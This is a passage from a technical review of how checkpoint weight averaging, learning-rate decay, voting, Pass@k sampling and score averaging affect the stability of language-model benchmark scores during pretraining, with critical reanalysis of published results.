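Averaging scored higher in every category and still led by 1.2 points overall after both models were fine-tuned. But the researchers report the best-scoring model from each method, and they tried several window lengths for averaging, which gave averaging more chances to score well by luck. When they compared the methods at five points between 2 and 10 trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining, the averages had a smaller advantage and closely matched real decay runs of 100 billion tokens.

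The averaged model had a higher loss than the other model, 0.697 against 0.675, but better benchmark scores. Tian and colleagues take this as a sign of better generalisation. Whatever the reason, a theory that predicts only the loss cannot fully explain why averaged models score well on benchmarks.

If decay and averaging remove the same noise, using both should add little. Tian and colleagues tried averaging checkpoints from within a decay phase and, separately, starting a decay phase from an averaged model. Neither improved on using one method alone. Ousherovitch and Wang argue that how the two methods interact still needs direct study, and they vary the final learning rate and the averaging separately.

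### What saved checkpoints cannot recover

An average of checkpoints can differ from the result of a real decay run. With the loss θ²/2 again, a starting weight of 1 and full-strength updates that each halve the weight, the checkpoints are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and their average is 0.469. A real decay run with strengths of three quarters, a half and a quarter goes from 1 to 0.625, 0.469 and then 0.410. The decay run ends lower because its later updates start from larger weights than those in the full-strength run, and the slope is steeper at larger weights.

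In *QAM*, Wang and colleagues choose the coefficients to correct this error. For these four checkpoints, the coefficients are 0.094, 0.406, 0.406 and 0.094, which give exactly 0.410. They prove that, for plain gradient descent and a given set of strengths, their coefficients are the only fixed ones that match the decay run on every quadratic loss.

They also prove that, when the loss is not quadratic, no calculation from the saved checkpoints can always recover the decayed model, even one more elaborate than an average. They construct two loss functions that lead to identical checkpoints, with identical gradients and losses at each one, but whose decay runs end in different places. This is possible because the decay runs pass through weights that the original run never visited, and the saved checkpoints carry no information about the loss there.

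Matching a decay run more closely leaves more noise in the average. By the formula for uncorrelated noise, the four *QAM* coefficients leave 35% of the variance, compared with 25% for a uniform average.

On the 3B and 9B models, Wang and colleagues also compared each average with the newest checkpoint and with the checkpoint in the window that scored best on the task. Two models, three window lengths, three sets of strengths and 15 tasks gave 270 comparisons of each kind.

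| Compared with | Average higher | Tie | Average lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest checkpoint | 219 | 14 | 37 |
| Best checkpoint for the task | 147 | 5 | 118 |

The second comparison is demanding because the checkpoint is chosen after the scores are known, which favors the luckiest one. The averages still won more often than they lost, although these comparisons are again far from independent.

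The theory behind the coefficients explains only part of these results. The researchers built other averages with the same mean checkpoint age and the same spread of ages, which their theory treats as equivalent to second order. Two averages matched in this way differed by as much as 15 points on GSM8K. Alternatives matched to the *QAM* averages scored 0.34 points higher than them on the 3B model and 0.68 higher on the 9B model. There is therefore no evidence that an exact match on quadratic losses improves benchmark scores. The benefit may come from giving less weight to the two ends of a long window.

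### Why the path between checkpoints matters

The bowl argument assumes that the loss stays low everywhere between the checkpoints, which is not true of neural networks in general. *ScheduleFree+* (2026) remarks that averaging their weights "obviously shouldn't work" because the loss has many separate low regions, but notes that it works well in practice.

Averaging the weights of two networks can fail even when both compute the same function. For example, a small network can have two hidden units, each of which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The first unit receives *x* and the second receives −*x*. The network subtracts the second unit's output from the first's, which gives *x*. Swapping the two units produces a second network that also outputs *x*. But every weight that is 1 in one network is −1 in the other, so the averaged weights are all 0 and the averaged network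 outputs 0 for any input.

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) measured this problem with the error barrier, which is the highest error on the straight line between two networks minus the mean of the two networks' errors. *Model Merging* (2026) gives the same definition for loss. If the barrier is zero, no mixture of the two networks has a higher error than that mean.

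Frankle and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers from the same initial weights but with different data orders. For all but the smallest network, error on the path between the two sets of weights rose to the level of random guessing. This rise almost disappeared when each pair shared the early part of training before splitting: the first 3% for a small network on CIFAR-10, and the first 20% for a larger one on ImageNet. After that point, randomness in training seems to leave both networks in the same region of low error.

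Two checkpoints from one run share all their training up to the older one, so they are good candidates for averaging once the earliest stage of training is over. But an average of ten checkpoints usually doesn't lie on the line between any two of them, so low barriers between pairs are encouraging but don't guarantee a good average. The window can also be too long. In the *QAM* experiments, using Tian and colleagues' coefficients to average 40 checkpoints of the 9B model, covering 1.56 trillion tokens, produced models that failed to generate and end their answers properly on GSM8K. Changing the coefficients restored normal answers and raised the mathematics score by 33 to 36 points.

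### Following the valley floor

Zhou and colleagues measured the validation loss along the line between neighbouring checkpoints of their 124-million-parameter language model. For raw checkpoints, the loss dipped in the middle, well below both ends, as one would expect if the two lay on opposite sides of a valley. When they did the same for neighbouring averages of eight checkpoints, the loss fell steadily from the older average to the newer one, as it would along the valley floor.

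Zhou and colleagues also studied the shape of the path using principal component analysis, which finds the straight line that captures the most variation among a set of points. In models of up to 2 billion parameters, one line captured over 94% of the variation among five consecutive averages. The variation among raw checkpoints was spread over several directions. They conclude that averaging reveals a nearly straight path of descent.

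The 94% is weaker evidence than it appears, because consecutive averages share seven of their eight checkpoints. Smoothing a random walk makes it straighter over a short stretch, although Zhou and colleagues argue that it would only shrink the walk. If the checkpoints followed a random walk in many dimensions with no preferred direction, one line would still capture about 96% of the variation in five consecutive averages. If the checkpoints instead had independent noise and no drift, the figure would be about 65%. The steady fall in loss from one average to the next is better evidence of a valley floor, since a random walk would not tend to lower the loss.

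The Extra-Merge method uses this direction to reduce the lag. It starts at the newest average and moves forward in small steps along the line through the last four averages until the loss stops improving. If moving forward lowers the loss, the average was behind the best point on the valley floor. Extra-Merge lowered validation loss in models from 124 million to 2 billion parameters. Part of this improvement follows from the method's design, because the search keeps only steps that lower the loss it measures.

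On Pythia-12B, Zhou and colleagues compared the methods on four benchmarks, using checkpoints from steps 130,000 to 140,000.

| Benchmark | Newest raw checkpoint | Uniform average | Extra-Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 31.66 | 32.21 | 32.76 |
| ARC Easy | 69.74 | 70.08 | 70.58 |
| HellaSwag | 49.98 | 50.10 | 50.14 |
| PIQA | 76.12 | 75.90 | 76.38 |
| Mean | 56.88 | 57.07 | 57.47 |

The uniform average gained only 0.19 points, and on PIQA it lost 0.22. Extra-Merge gained 0.59, but the researchers used the average benchmark score to decide how far to move, so the final scores favour it. A fair comparison would need separate questions for that choice. The uniform average's small gain fits the theory, since these checkpoints come from late in the run, when the learning rate was already low.

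### When an average behaves like an ensemble

Averaging predictions often improves on a single model, and a weight average can sometimes get a similar benefit from one model. Izmailov and colleagues explain when. Let *f*(θ) be the probability that a model gives to some answer. If the checkpoints lie close together, *f* is nearly a straight-line function of the weights, and the same cancellation that makes the average's score close to the mean score gives

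$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(\theta_i) - f(\bar\theta) = O(\Delta^2),$$

where Δ is the largest distance from a checkpoint to the average. Predictions of individual checkpoints differ from one another in proportion to Δ itself. Halving the distances therefore roughly halves the disagreement among the checkpoints, but cuts the gap between the weight average and the ensemble to about a quarter.

They checked this on CIFAR-100 with copies of a network saved while the learning rate rose and fell. The weight average and the ensemble chose the same label for 95.3% of the test images, whereas consecutive copies agreed on at most 87.3%.

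Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, worked out which of the two should have the lower loss. They considered two models whose logits change almost linearly along the line between them. For the midpoint, and leaving out a factor that adjusts the models' confidence, their result is

$$L_{\text{average}} - L_{\text{ensemble}} \approx \frac{1}{8}\left(-\frac{d^2L}{d\alpha^2} + E\bigl[\text{Var}(\Delta f)\bigr]\right).$$

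α runs from 0 at one model to 1 at the other, and Δ*f* is the difference between their logits. The ensemble in this formula averages logits, not probabilities. The first term favours weight averaging when the loss curves upwards between the models. The second term favours the ensemble and is small when the two models give similar logits or when the averaged model puts most of its probability on one answer.

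They tested the formula on image models fine-tuned separately from the same pretrained weights. Its predictions correlated strongly with the measured differences, except at the highest learning rate, where the models had moved far apart. At high learning rates, some pairs had an error barrier between them, and the ensembles did better than the averaged models. Neighbouring pretraining checkpoints are usually much closer together, so the approximation should hold better for them, but the experiment did not include any.

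Wortsman and colleagues also point out that an upward-curving error between two models does not guarantee that the midpoint is better than both. The lowest error may be at one end, as with the drifting checkpoints.

Ensembling usually improves calibration, meaning how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Averaging weights did not have the same effect when Wortsman and colleagues combined 20 models that differed only in their random seeds. The two methods may therefore give more similar results on accuracy than on metrics that use the model's probabilities, such as bits-per-byte.

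## How much steadier do scores become in experiments?

Two published experiments directly test whether combining checkpoints steadies benchmark scores. Nishida and colleagues found that averaging reduced the spread of the 13B LLM-jp model's overall score by about a third, and that voting also steadied its scores. In *MaP*, Wang and colleagues found that averaging made later checkpoints outscore earlier ones more consistently. However, the reduction in spread is much smaller than it would be if the checkpoints' noise were independent, and part of the *MaP* result is based on very short curves.

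### Averaging and voting on the LLM-jp models

Nishida and colleagues combined each checkpoint with the ones just before it, in windows of 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20 checkpoints. They tested the averaged models on all task categories, but tested voting only on multiple choice, inference and examinations. They calculated the mean and standard deviation of the scores over the last 20% of the run, because developers usually choose a model and report its scores at that stage. For the 13B model, this stretch contains about 105 checkpoints.

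The raw checkpoints had a mean overall score of 47.7 points, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Averaging checkpoints gave results including 48.0 ± 0.5, 48.1 ± 0.5 and 48.3 ± 0.4, and larger windows generally produced higher means and smaller standard deviations. The highest of these means is 0.6 points above the raw mean, a gain equal to the raw standard deviation. Most individual categories also improved on both measures, and the researchers report similar trends at the other model sizes.

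Voting also reduced the variation and raised mean scores, but averaging raised mean scores more, particularly with large windows. The extra points from averaging most likely come from the curvature of the loss, because a model that only matched the mean score of its window would score slightly below the newest checkpoints.

### Why the spread fell by only a third

If the noise in different checkpoints were independent, a window of 20 would divide the standard deviation by 4.5. A fall from 0.6 to 0.4 points divides it by only 1.5. One explanation is that neighbouring checkpoints share much of their noise. If the average correlation between checkpoints in a window is ρ, and *r* is the share of the variance that remains, then

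$$\rho = \frac{nr-1}{n-1}.$$

Here *r* is (0.4/0.6)², or 0.44. The table shows the correlation this implies for the three larger windows. The last column allows for rounding, since a published 0.4 could be anything from 0.35 to 0.45 and a published 0.6 anything from 0.55 to 0.65.

| Window | Standard deviation if noise were independent | Correlation implied by 0.4 | Range allowed by rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
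| 5 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.11 to 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.21 to 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.25 to 0.65 |

With a correlation of about 0.4, averaging over even a very long window would leave about 40% of the variance, or about 63% of the standard deviation.

But a rising trend would produce the same figures without any correlation. Suppose the noise is independent, with a standard deviation of 0.46 points, and the model's score climbs steadily by 1.3 points over the last fifth of training. The standard deviation would then be 0.6 for raw scores and 0.4 for averages of 20. Averaging would have removed nearly all the noise, and the remaining variation would be real progress.

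A climb of roughly that size is plausible. Nishida, Oda and colleagues found that, for most of the LLM-jp models, the overall score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training tokens. A model that gains 10 points with every tenfold increase in tokens would gain about 1 point over the last fifth of its run. Subtracting a fitted trend from both series before calculating their standard deviations would help separate the two explanations.

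Some of the remaining variation may also come from borderline questions, since a small change in an averaged model's weights can still flip its answers to them.

The figure of 0.4 is uncertain. The last fifth of the run contains only about five non-overlapping windows of 20 checkpoints. A standard deviation estimated from five independent values is typically off by about a third, so a repeat of the run could easily give 0.3 or 0.5.

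### The learning rate was already low

The models belong to the LLM-jp-3 series, which used a cosine schedule, according to *LLM-jp-3 and beyond* (Oda, 2025). In this schedule, the learning rate rises briefly and then falls along a smooth curve for the rest of training, so these runs had no stable phase. *大規模言語モデルの事前学習と中間学習* (Suzuki, 2025), a set of slides on LLM-jp's training methods, describes a version in which the rate ends at a tenth of its peak. If the 13B run followed that version, its learning rate fell from about 19% to 10% of the peak during the stretch that Nishida and colleagues measured.

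At such low learning rates, a checkpoint should contain less of the noise that averaging removes, so the experiment is closer to a test of averaging in a decay phase than in a stable phase. Averaging might have helped more at a constant high rate. The experiment also shows that scores can keep fluctuating when the learning rate is low.

A low learning rate also makes correlated noise more likely, because later updates take longer to replace the effects of earlier ones. Oda gives 0.1 as the usual weight decay setting, and Suzuki's comparison of schedules used a peak learning rate of 0.0003. With those values, and if only weight decay erased noise, the weights in the last fifth of the run would reflect updates from about 260,000 steps back, even though that part of the run is only about 100,000 steps long. The effects of updates probably fade much sooner than that, but a correlation of 0.4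 would not be surprising.

LLM-jp has since adopted a schedule with a long stable phase for its next series, LLM-jp-4. Repeating the experiment on those models would show whether averaging steadies scores more when the learning rate is high.

### Single answers

Nishida and colleagues also measured how often answers to individual questions changed, using MTV and the instability score. On an exact-match question, MTV is the share of steps at which the answer switches between right and wrong. The instability score compares the answers themselves. In multiple choice, inference and examinations, both measures fell for the 13B model as the window grew, with either averaging or voting. Averaging also lowered both measures in the other six categories.

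In this comparison, voting did better. The researchers conclude that it steadied individual answers more, while averaging did more for mean scores. They don't establish why, but they list as one advantage of voting that it avoids any errors introduced by mixing weights. Unlike a vote, which can only repeat an answer from one of the checkpoints, an averaged model is a new model and can give an answer that none of them gave.

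The curves for five questions from JCommonsenseQA, a Japanese test of common sense, are visibly smoother after averaging or voting. The researchers chose the five questions with the highest MTV before smoothing, where the method had the most variation to remove, so the measurements over whole categories are better evidence of its typical effect.

Much of the fall in those measurements must come from overlap between consecutive windows. Suppose each checkpoint answers a two-option question correctly with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The answer then switches between right and wrong 42% of the time from one checkpoint to the next. In a moving majority vote of 19 checkpoints, each step replaces one checkpoint, so the result can change only if the other 18 split nine to nine. The result changes at 1.6% of steps. But two majority votes with no checkpoints in common would still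 disagree 6.3% of the time.

If the checkpoints are right only half the time, the moving vote changes at 9% of steps, while the answer from raw checkpoints changes at 50%. Two separate votes would still disagree 50% of the time, so voting would make the answer look steadier but no more dependable.

### *MaP*: do later checkpoints score higher?

Wang and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure how consistently scores rise with training. They trained a dense model with 1 billion parameters and two mixture-of-experts models with 4 and 8 billion. During a run of 1 trillion tokens, they tested raw checkpoints and averages of five checkpoints, each with and without Pass@16, which is the chance that at least one of 16 sampled answers is correct.

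The table gives tau on two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and the harder MATH) and two sets of programming problems (HumanEval and MBPP).

| Model | Method | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Raw checkpoints | 0.816 | 0.833 | 0.133 | 0.761 | 0.635 |
| 1B | Average of 5 | 0.812 | 0.800 | 0.705 | 0.828 | 0.786 |
| 1B | Pass@16 | 0.800 | 0.889 | 0.366 | 0.783 | 0.710 |
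| 1B | Both | 0.950 | 0.891 | 0.492 | 0.862 | 0.799 |
| 4B | Raw checkpoints | 0.801 | 0.663 | 0.274 | 0.824 | 0.640 |
| 4B | Average of 5 | 0.826 | 0.701 | 0.369 | 0.926 | 0.705 |
| 4B | Pass@16 | 0.660 | 0.812 | 0.605 | 0.779 | 0.714 |
| 4B | Both | 0.869 | 0.617 | 0.750 | 0.878 | 0.779 |
| 8B | Raw checkpoints | 0.863 | 0.788 | 0.378 | 0.579 | 0.652 |
| 8B | Average of 5 | 0.910 | 0.874 | 0.310 | 0.839 | 0.733 |
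| 8B | Pass@16 | 0.871 | 0.850 | 0.374 | 0.794 | 0.722 |
| 8B | Both | 0.926 | 0.895 | 0.631 | 0.778 | 0.808 |

The table gives a mean of 0.710 for the 1B model with Pass@16, which is the average of the four values in that row, but *MaP* gives 0.562. Pass@16 raised the 1B model's mean, although the published figure would suggest that it made the scores less consistent.

Averaging five checkpoints raised the mean tau for all three models. For the 1B model, it rose from 0.635 to 0.786, so the later checkpoint scored higher in about 89% of pairs instead of 82%. Nearly all of that gain came from HumanEval, where tau rose from 0.133 to 0.705, while tau fell slightly on GSM8K and MATH. For the 8B model, about 80% of the total gain came from MBPP, and tau on HumanEval fell from 0.378 to 0.310. Only the 4B model's tau rose on all four benchmarks.

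Wang and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals for the 1B model, comparing raw checkpoints with the combination of averaging and Pass@16.

| Benchmark | Tau, raw checkpoints | Tau, both methods |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 0.133 (−0.314 to 0.568) | 0.492 (0.000 to 0.892) |
| MBPP | 0.761 (0.545 to 0.911) | 0.862 (0.626 to 1.000) |
| GSM8K | 0.816 (0.555 to 0.982) | 0.950 (0.820 to 1.000) |
| MATH | 0.833 (0.313 to 1.000) | 0.891 (0.539 to 1.000) |

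The intervals are wide, and each pair overlaps. Overlap does not rule out a real difference, because both curves come from the same run and share some random variation. An interval for the difference between the two taus would be a better test. These intervals also do not isolate the effect of averaging.

### Four, eight or twelve checkpoints

Wang and colleagues also tested averages of 4, 8 and 12 checkpoints, saved 12.5 billion tokens apart, on 14 benchmarks. The table shows the mean tau and individual results for MMLU, CMATH (a Chinese school mathematics test) and SQuAD2.0 (a reading test).

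| Checkpoints averaged | Mean tau, 14 benchmarks | Benchmarks with higher tau than raw | MMLU | CMATH | SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (raw) | 0.32 | – | 0.248 | 0.220 | 0.042 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 13 | 0.200 | 0.700 | 0.117 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 13 | 0.282 | 0.684 | 0.116 |
| 12 | 0.51 | 11 | 0.389 | 0.254 | 0.667 |

Averaging four checkpoints raised tau on every benchmark except MMLU. Averaging eight raised it on every benchmark except MBPP, where it fell from 0.216 to 0.158. Averaging twelve gave irregular results. Tau was higher than with eight on four benchmarks and lower on ten, and some of the changes were very large.

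A likely reason is that the curves for windows of 12 have very few points. Nine points make 36 pairs, so if no scores are tied, tau must be a multiple of 1/18. Eight of the 14 values for windows of 12 fit this pattern, including 0.389, 0.722 and 0.944, and the others fit nine points with a few ties. The same reasoning gives 13 points for windows of eight and 20 for the raw series. If the nine windows moved forward one checkpoint at a time through those 20, even the first and last windows would share four checkpoints.

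Individual taus from such short curves are unreliable. If scores had no trend, tau would have a standard deviation of about 0.16 with 20 independent points and 0.27 with nine, and overlap increases the uncertainty. The fall on MMLU from 0.248 to 0.200 is therefore too small to interpret. The CMATH tau of 0.254 comes from 22 pairs in the right order, 13 in the wrong order and one tie. This result does not show that a window of 12 is too long for mathematics.

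Improvement on 13 of 14 benchmarks is stronger evidence than any single value, even though the benchmarks share checkpoints and some test similar skills. Overlap between windows could explain part of the improvement.

The taus are also hard to compare between experiments. Wang and colleagues used the 8B model by default in their analyses, yet the raw tau on GSM8K is 0.863 in their comparison of four methods and 0.332 in their test of window lengths. The two tests may cover different stretches of training, and a longer stretch contains more real progress, which raises tau even if the scores are just as noisy.

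### Why *MaP* adds Pass@k

Averaging weights leaves measurement noise in place. To reduce it, Wang and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each mathematics and programming problem and calculated Pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* answers is correct. For a model that solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, this is

$$q_k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

If *S* of *n* sampled answers are correct, the standard estimate of Pass@k is

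$$\hat q_k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-S}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the chance that *k* answers drawn from the *n* samples are all wrong. Wang and colleagues use an approximate formula to argue that this estimate has a much lower variance than a single attempt. But the formula assumes that *n* is large, and they drew only 16 answers for Pass@16. When *n* and *k* are both 16, the estimate is 1 if any answer is correct and 0 if none is, so it is a yes-or-no result like a single attempt, with variance *q*₁₆(1 − *q*₁₆). The table compares this variance with that of a single attempt and of the plain average of 16 attempts.

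| Chance of solving the problem per attempt | Single attempt | Mean of 16 attempts | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.0006 | 0.126 |
| 5% | 0.048 | 0.0030 | 0.246 |
| 20% | 0.160 | 0.0100 | 0.027 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.0156 | 0.00002 |

Pass@16 has lower variance than a single attempt on problems that the model solves more than about 12% of the time, but higher variance on harder problems. Averaging the scores of 16 attempts divides the variance by 16 on every problem, so it reduces sampling noise more directly.

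Pass@16 nevertheless gave the higher tau. In a separate test on raw checkpoints, mean tau over the same four benchmarks was 0.49 with greedy decoding, 0.54 with Pass@1 (the average of 16 attempts), 0.56 with both Pass@2 and Pass@4, and 0.65 with Pass@16. Every Pass@k score used 16 samples per problem, so most of the improvement came from increasing *k* rather than from sampling more answers.

This is probably because Pass@16 is more sensitive to progress on hard problems. If a model's chance of solving a problem rises from 1% to 2%, its expected Pass@1 score rises by 1 point, but its expected Pass@16 score rises from 15% to 28%. For a small model that fails most problems, such gains may make up much of what it learns. On problems the model already solves half the time, Pass@16 is almost 100% and can hardly rise further. A steadier Pass@16 curve therefore partly measures how many problems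 the model can solve at least occasionally, which is different from what Pass@1 measures.

In the comparison of four methods, Pass@16 alone raised the mean tau by about 0.07 in each model. Averaging alone raised it by 0.15, 0.07 and 0.08 in the 1B, 4B and 8B models, and the two together raised it by 0.16, 0.14 and 0.16. The combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains in the two larger models and smaller than the sum in the 1B model, although Wang and colleagues call the effect synergistic. The two methods still seem to complement each other, as one would expect if they act on different sources of volatility. The combination had the highest tau in eight of the 12 comparisons, but on MATH it gave the 4B model a lower tau than raw checkpoints did, 0.617 against 0.663.

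Pass@k does not suit multiple-choice tests, because a model can succeed by guessing. Four random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 68% of the time. On CMMLU, a Chinese counterpart of MMLU, tau fell from 0.910 with greedy decoding to 0.304 with Pass@4. *MaP* therefore keeps the usual scoring for such tests and relies on averaging alone to steady the scores.

Pass@k also costs more than averaging, which needs only one evaluation of one model. Wang and colleagues estimate, using a formula based on typical prices for using a model, that sampling 16 answers per problem costs about 11.5 times as much as sampling one. The increase is less than 16 times because the model can reuse its processing of the question.

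## Would averaging the scores do as well as averaging the weights?

Averaging scores should steady an evaluation curve about as well as averaging weights, and it takes less compute if the developer already tests every checkpoint. But it predicts the model's score after a decay phase less accurately, because parameter noise lowers each checkpoint's score and averaging the scores does not undo that loss.

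Score averaging means testing each checkpoint separately and taking the mean of the results. If the checkpoints in a window score 44, 42 and 45, the window's score is 43.7. The method works with any metric, and a developer can apply it to old results after deleting the weights.

### What each method measures

The mean score of a window is the expected score of a checkpoint picked from it at random. Averaging the checkpoints' weights or combining their answers by vote creates a new system, which can score higher or lower than that mean. The table is for a developer who already tests every raw checkpoint and uses uniform coefficients.

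| | Score averaging | Checkpoint averaging | Checkpoint ensemble (voting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures | Typical recent checkpoint | One averaged model | Several checkpoints voting together |
| Mean age of what it combines | (*n* − 1)/2 spacings | (*n* − 1)/2 spacings | (*n* − 1)/2 spacings |
| Extra evaluations per point | None | One | None |
| Must store | Scores | Weights | Answers |
| Parameter noise | Reduced | Reduced | Usually reduced |
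| Noise from sampled answers | Reduced | Not reduced | Usually reduced |

Score averaging has an advantage when models sample their answers. It combines *n* separate evaluations, so lucky and unlucky samples partly cancel, whereas an averaged model gets only one evaluation. Suppose that parameter noise and sampling noise each contribute a variance of 1 to a raw score, and that both are independent across checkpoints. To first order, five checkpoints then give these results:

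| Method | Parameter noise | Sampling noise | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One raw checkpoint | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Mean of five scores | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Average of five checkpoints' weights | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| The same, with five sampled answers per question | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

With greedy decoding, which has no sampling noise, averaging the scores should give about as steady a result as averaging the weights. Neither method removes the random variation that comes from the choice of test questions or from a run's initial weights.

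### Does score averaging improve decisions?

Heineman and colleagues tested whether score averaging helps developers choose training data. They used models trained on 25 different datasets and asked how often small models rank two datasets in the same order as large models do. This share is the decision accuracy. For a benchmark *B*, small models *s*, large models *m* and the set *P* of all pairs of datasets, it is

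$$\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(a,b)\in P}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\text{sign}(B(s_a)-B(s_b))=\text{sign}(B(m_a)-B(m_b))\bigr].$$

The bracket equals 1 if the two rankings agree and 0 if they do not. Guessing gives 50% on average. When there are no ties, Kendall's tau is twice the decision accuracy minus 1, so the two measures differ only in scale.

The small models had 60 million parameters and the large ones about 1 billion. When the researchers ranked datasets by average bits-per-byte over 30 benchmarks, single checkpoints gave a decision accuracy of 68.9%. Averaging the scores of the last five checkpoints raised it to 70.7% when applied only to the small models, 69.5% when applied only to the large ones, and 71.3% when applied to both. The 2.4-point gain from averaging both means that about seven more of the 300 dataset pairs were ranked correctly.

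Averaging scores also improved predictions of a 13B model's score from small models. The method fits one curve that links model size and training tokens to loss, and another that links loss to the benchmark score. Averaging the small models' last five scores cut the prediction error for the 30-benchmark average from 1.03 to 0.86 percentage points. Both errors were measured against an averaged score for the 13B model.

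Heineman and colleagues write that averaging improved decision accuracy on all but two tasks and prediction error on 20 of 30. Their full results for the 30 individual benchmarks are less favourable:

| Measure | Better | Unchanged | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision accuracy, bits-per-byte | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Decision accuracy, usual metric | 13 | 11 | 6 |
| Prediction error, bits-per-byte | 11 | 1 | 18 |
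| Prediction error, usual metric | 19 | 1 | 10 |

The decision accuracy rows compare single checkpoints with averaging on both sides. "All but two" fits the bits-per-byte results only if a task counts as improved when any of the three ways of averaging helped, and if ties don't count against averaging. The two exceptions are then ARC Easy and SocialIQA, a test of social common sense. The figure of 20 out of 30 for prediction error fits the usual metrics if the single tie counts as an improvement. Four of the other 19 improvements are only 0.01 points. The largest change is an increase in error from 27 to 84 points on one variant of GSM8K.

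Eleven of the unchanged results in each decision accuracy row are the mathematics and code benchmarks. Averaging would be unlikely to leave all eleven unchanged when benchmarks like GSM8K are so noisy. More likely, the analysis had only one checkpoint's scores for these tasks, so there was nothing to average.

Averaging did change the results on the 19 knowledge benchmarks, but decision accuracy rose by a mean of only 0.3 points with bits-per-byte and 0.4 with the usual metrics. The 2.4-point gain for the 30-benchmark average is therefore unusual. It is also hard to explain from the gains in each category, because the average of the knowledge benchmarks gained 0.4 points and the averages for mathematics and code gained nothing. If some checkpoints lacked mathematics and code scores, their overall averages would cover different tasks, and part of the gain could come from correcting that mismatch.

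Gains should be small if most wrong decisions have causes other than checkpoint noise. For example, one dataset may really be better for a 60-million-parameter model and another for a 1-billion-parameter model. Averaging makes that difference clearer but cannot remove it.

Score averaging seems more useful for judging unfinished runs. Heineman and colleagues compared the ranking of the 1B models partway through training with their ranking at the end. At almost every point in training, an exponential moving average of the scores predicted the final ranking better than a single checkpoint's scores did. Both rankings use models of the same size, so noise probably causes a larger share of the errors.

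### Changing the metric instead

Heineman and colleagues made a much larger difference by replacing accuracy and similar metrics with bits-per-byte. In 1B models, this raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K and from 2.0 to 41.8 on the programming test MBPP. When 150-million-parameter models were used to predict the 1B ranking, the change raised decision accuracy from 46.0% to 76.7% on GSM8K and from 68.3% to 95.3% on MBPP.

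The table compares the two remedies for the 60-million-parameter models by mean decision accuracy over the 19 knowledge benchmarks.

| Metric | Single checkpoints | Mean of last five scores |
|---|---|---|
| Usual metric | 69.5% | 69.9% |
| Bits-per-byte | 79.1% | 79.4% |

Changing the metric gained almost 10 points, while averaging gained less than half a point with either metric. Averaging only reduces noise, whereas bits-per-byte can also reveal differences between models that fail nearly every question and so have almost equal accuracy. Across benchmarks, Heineman and colleagues found that the signal-to-noise ratio explained about 63% of the variation in decision accuracy, while neither signal nor noise alone tracked it well.

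Bits-per-byte has drawbacks too. Decision accuracy uses the same metric for the small and large models, so the 95.3% on MBPP reflects how well the small models' scores predicted which large models would assign higher probability to the reference programs, and doesn't directly measure which would write more working programs. Bits-per-byte also made the 13B model's score harder to predict on some benchmarks. On the trivia test Jeopardy, the relative prediction error rose from 3.5% to 18.6%.

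*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) describes the same problem in models of 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy on individual tasks varied considerably between checkpoints, especially in small models, so the researchers also looked at bits-per-byte and at averages over eight tasks.

Heineman and colleagues also tried removing the noisy parts of a test. Keeping only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points over the full test, and keeping the best six AutoBencher topics raised it by 5 points. They suggest that a low ratio may indicate poor questions, since 10 of the 20 MMLU subjects with many known errors were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. But MMLU has 57 subjects, so chance alone would produce an overlap of about seven. Unlike averaging, dropping subjects also narrows what the test covers.

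### Score averaging in a recent study

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* uses score averaging for its main results. Its 12 pairs of models cover three sizes, from 500 million to 3 billion parameters, and four mixtures of training text. One model in each pair first trained for 500 steps on artificial strings of brackets. The researchers tested both models every 1,000 steps and averaged the gap between their scores over the six checkpoints from step 5,000 to 10,000.

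On BLiMP, the grammar test, the gap between paired models at step 10,000 differed from the six-checkpoint mean gap by 1.5 points on average. For one pair of 500M models, the bracket training seemed to add 2.9 points at step 10,000, but the mean gap was −0.3, and the model with bracket training scored higher at only two of the six checkpoints. On the average of ten general benchmarks, the single-checkpoint and mean gaps differed by 0.54 points and never ranked a pair differently.

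Some of this agreement is automatic, because step 10,000 is one of the six checkpoints in the mean. When the researchers averaged only steps 5,000 to 9,000, the result for general benchmarks disagreed with step 10,000 in two of the 12 pairs.

Some of the disagreement may also be more than noise. The learning rate stayed constant until step 9,000 and then fell to a tenth of its peak, so five of the six checkpoints come from before the decay phase and one from after it. Across all 12 pairs, bracket training raised general benchmark scores by an average of 1.6 points at step 10,000 and 1.2 points over the six checkpoints. If bracket training really helps more after decay, the six-checkpoint mean understates its effect on the finished model.

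Score averaging also left differences between runs. The researchers repeated one 3B pair with three random seeds, which changed the initial weights and the data order. The gap on general benchmarks was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. On BLiMP it was −0.3, 0.1 and 0.9, so the sign of the gap depended on the seed even after scores were averaged over six checkpoints.

### *MaP*'s case for averaging weights

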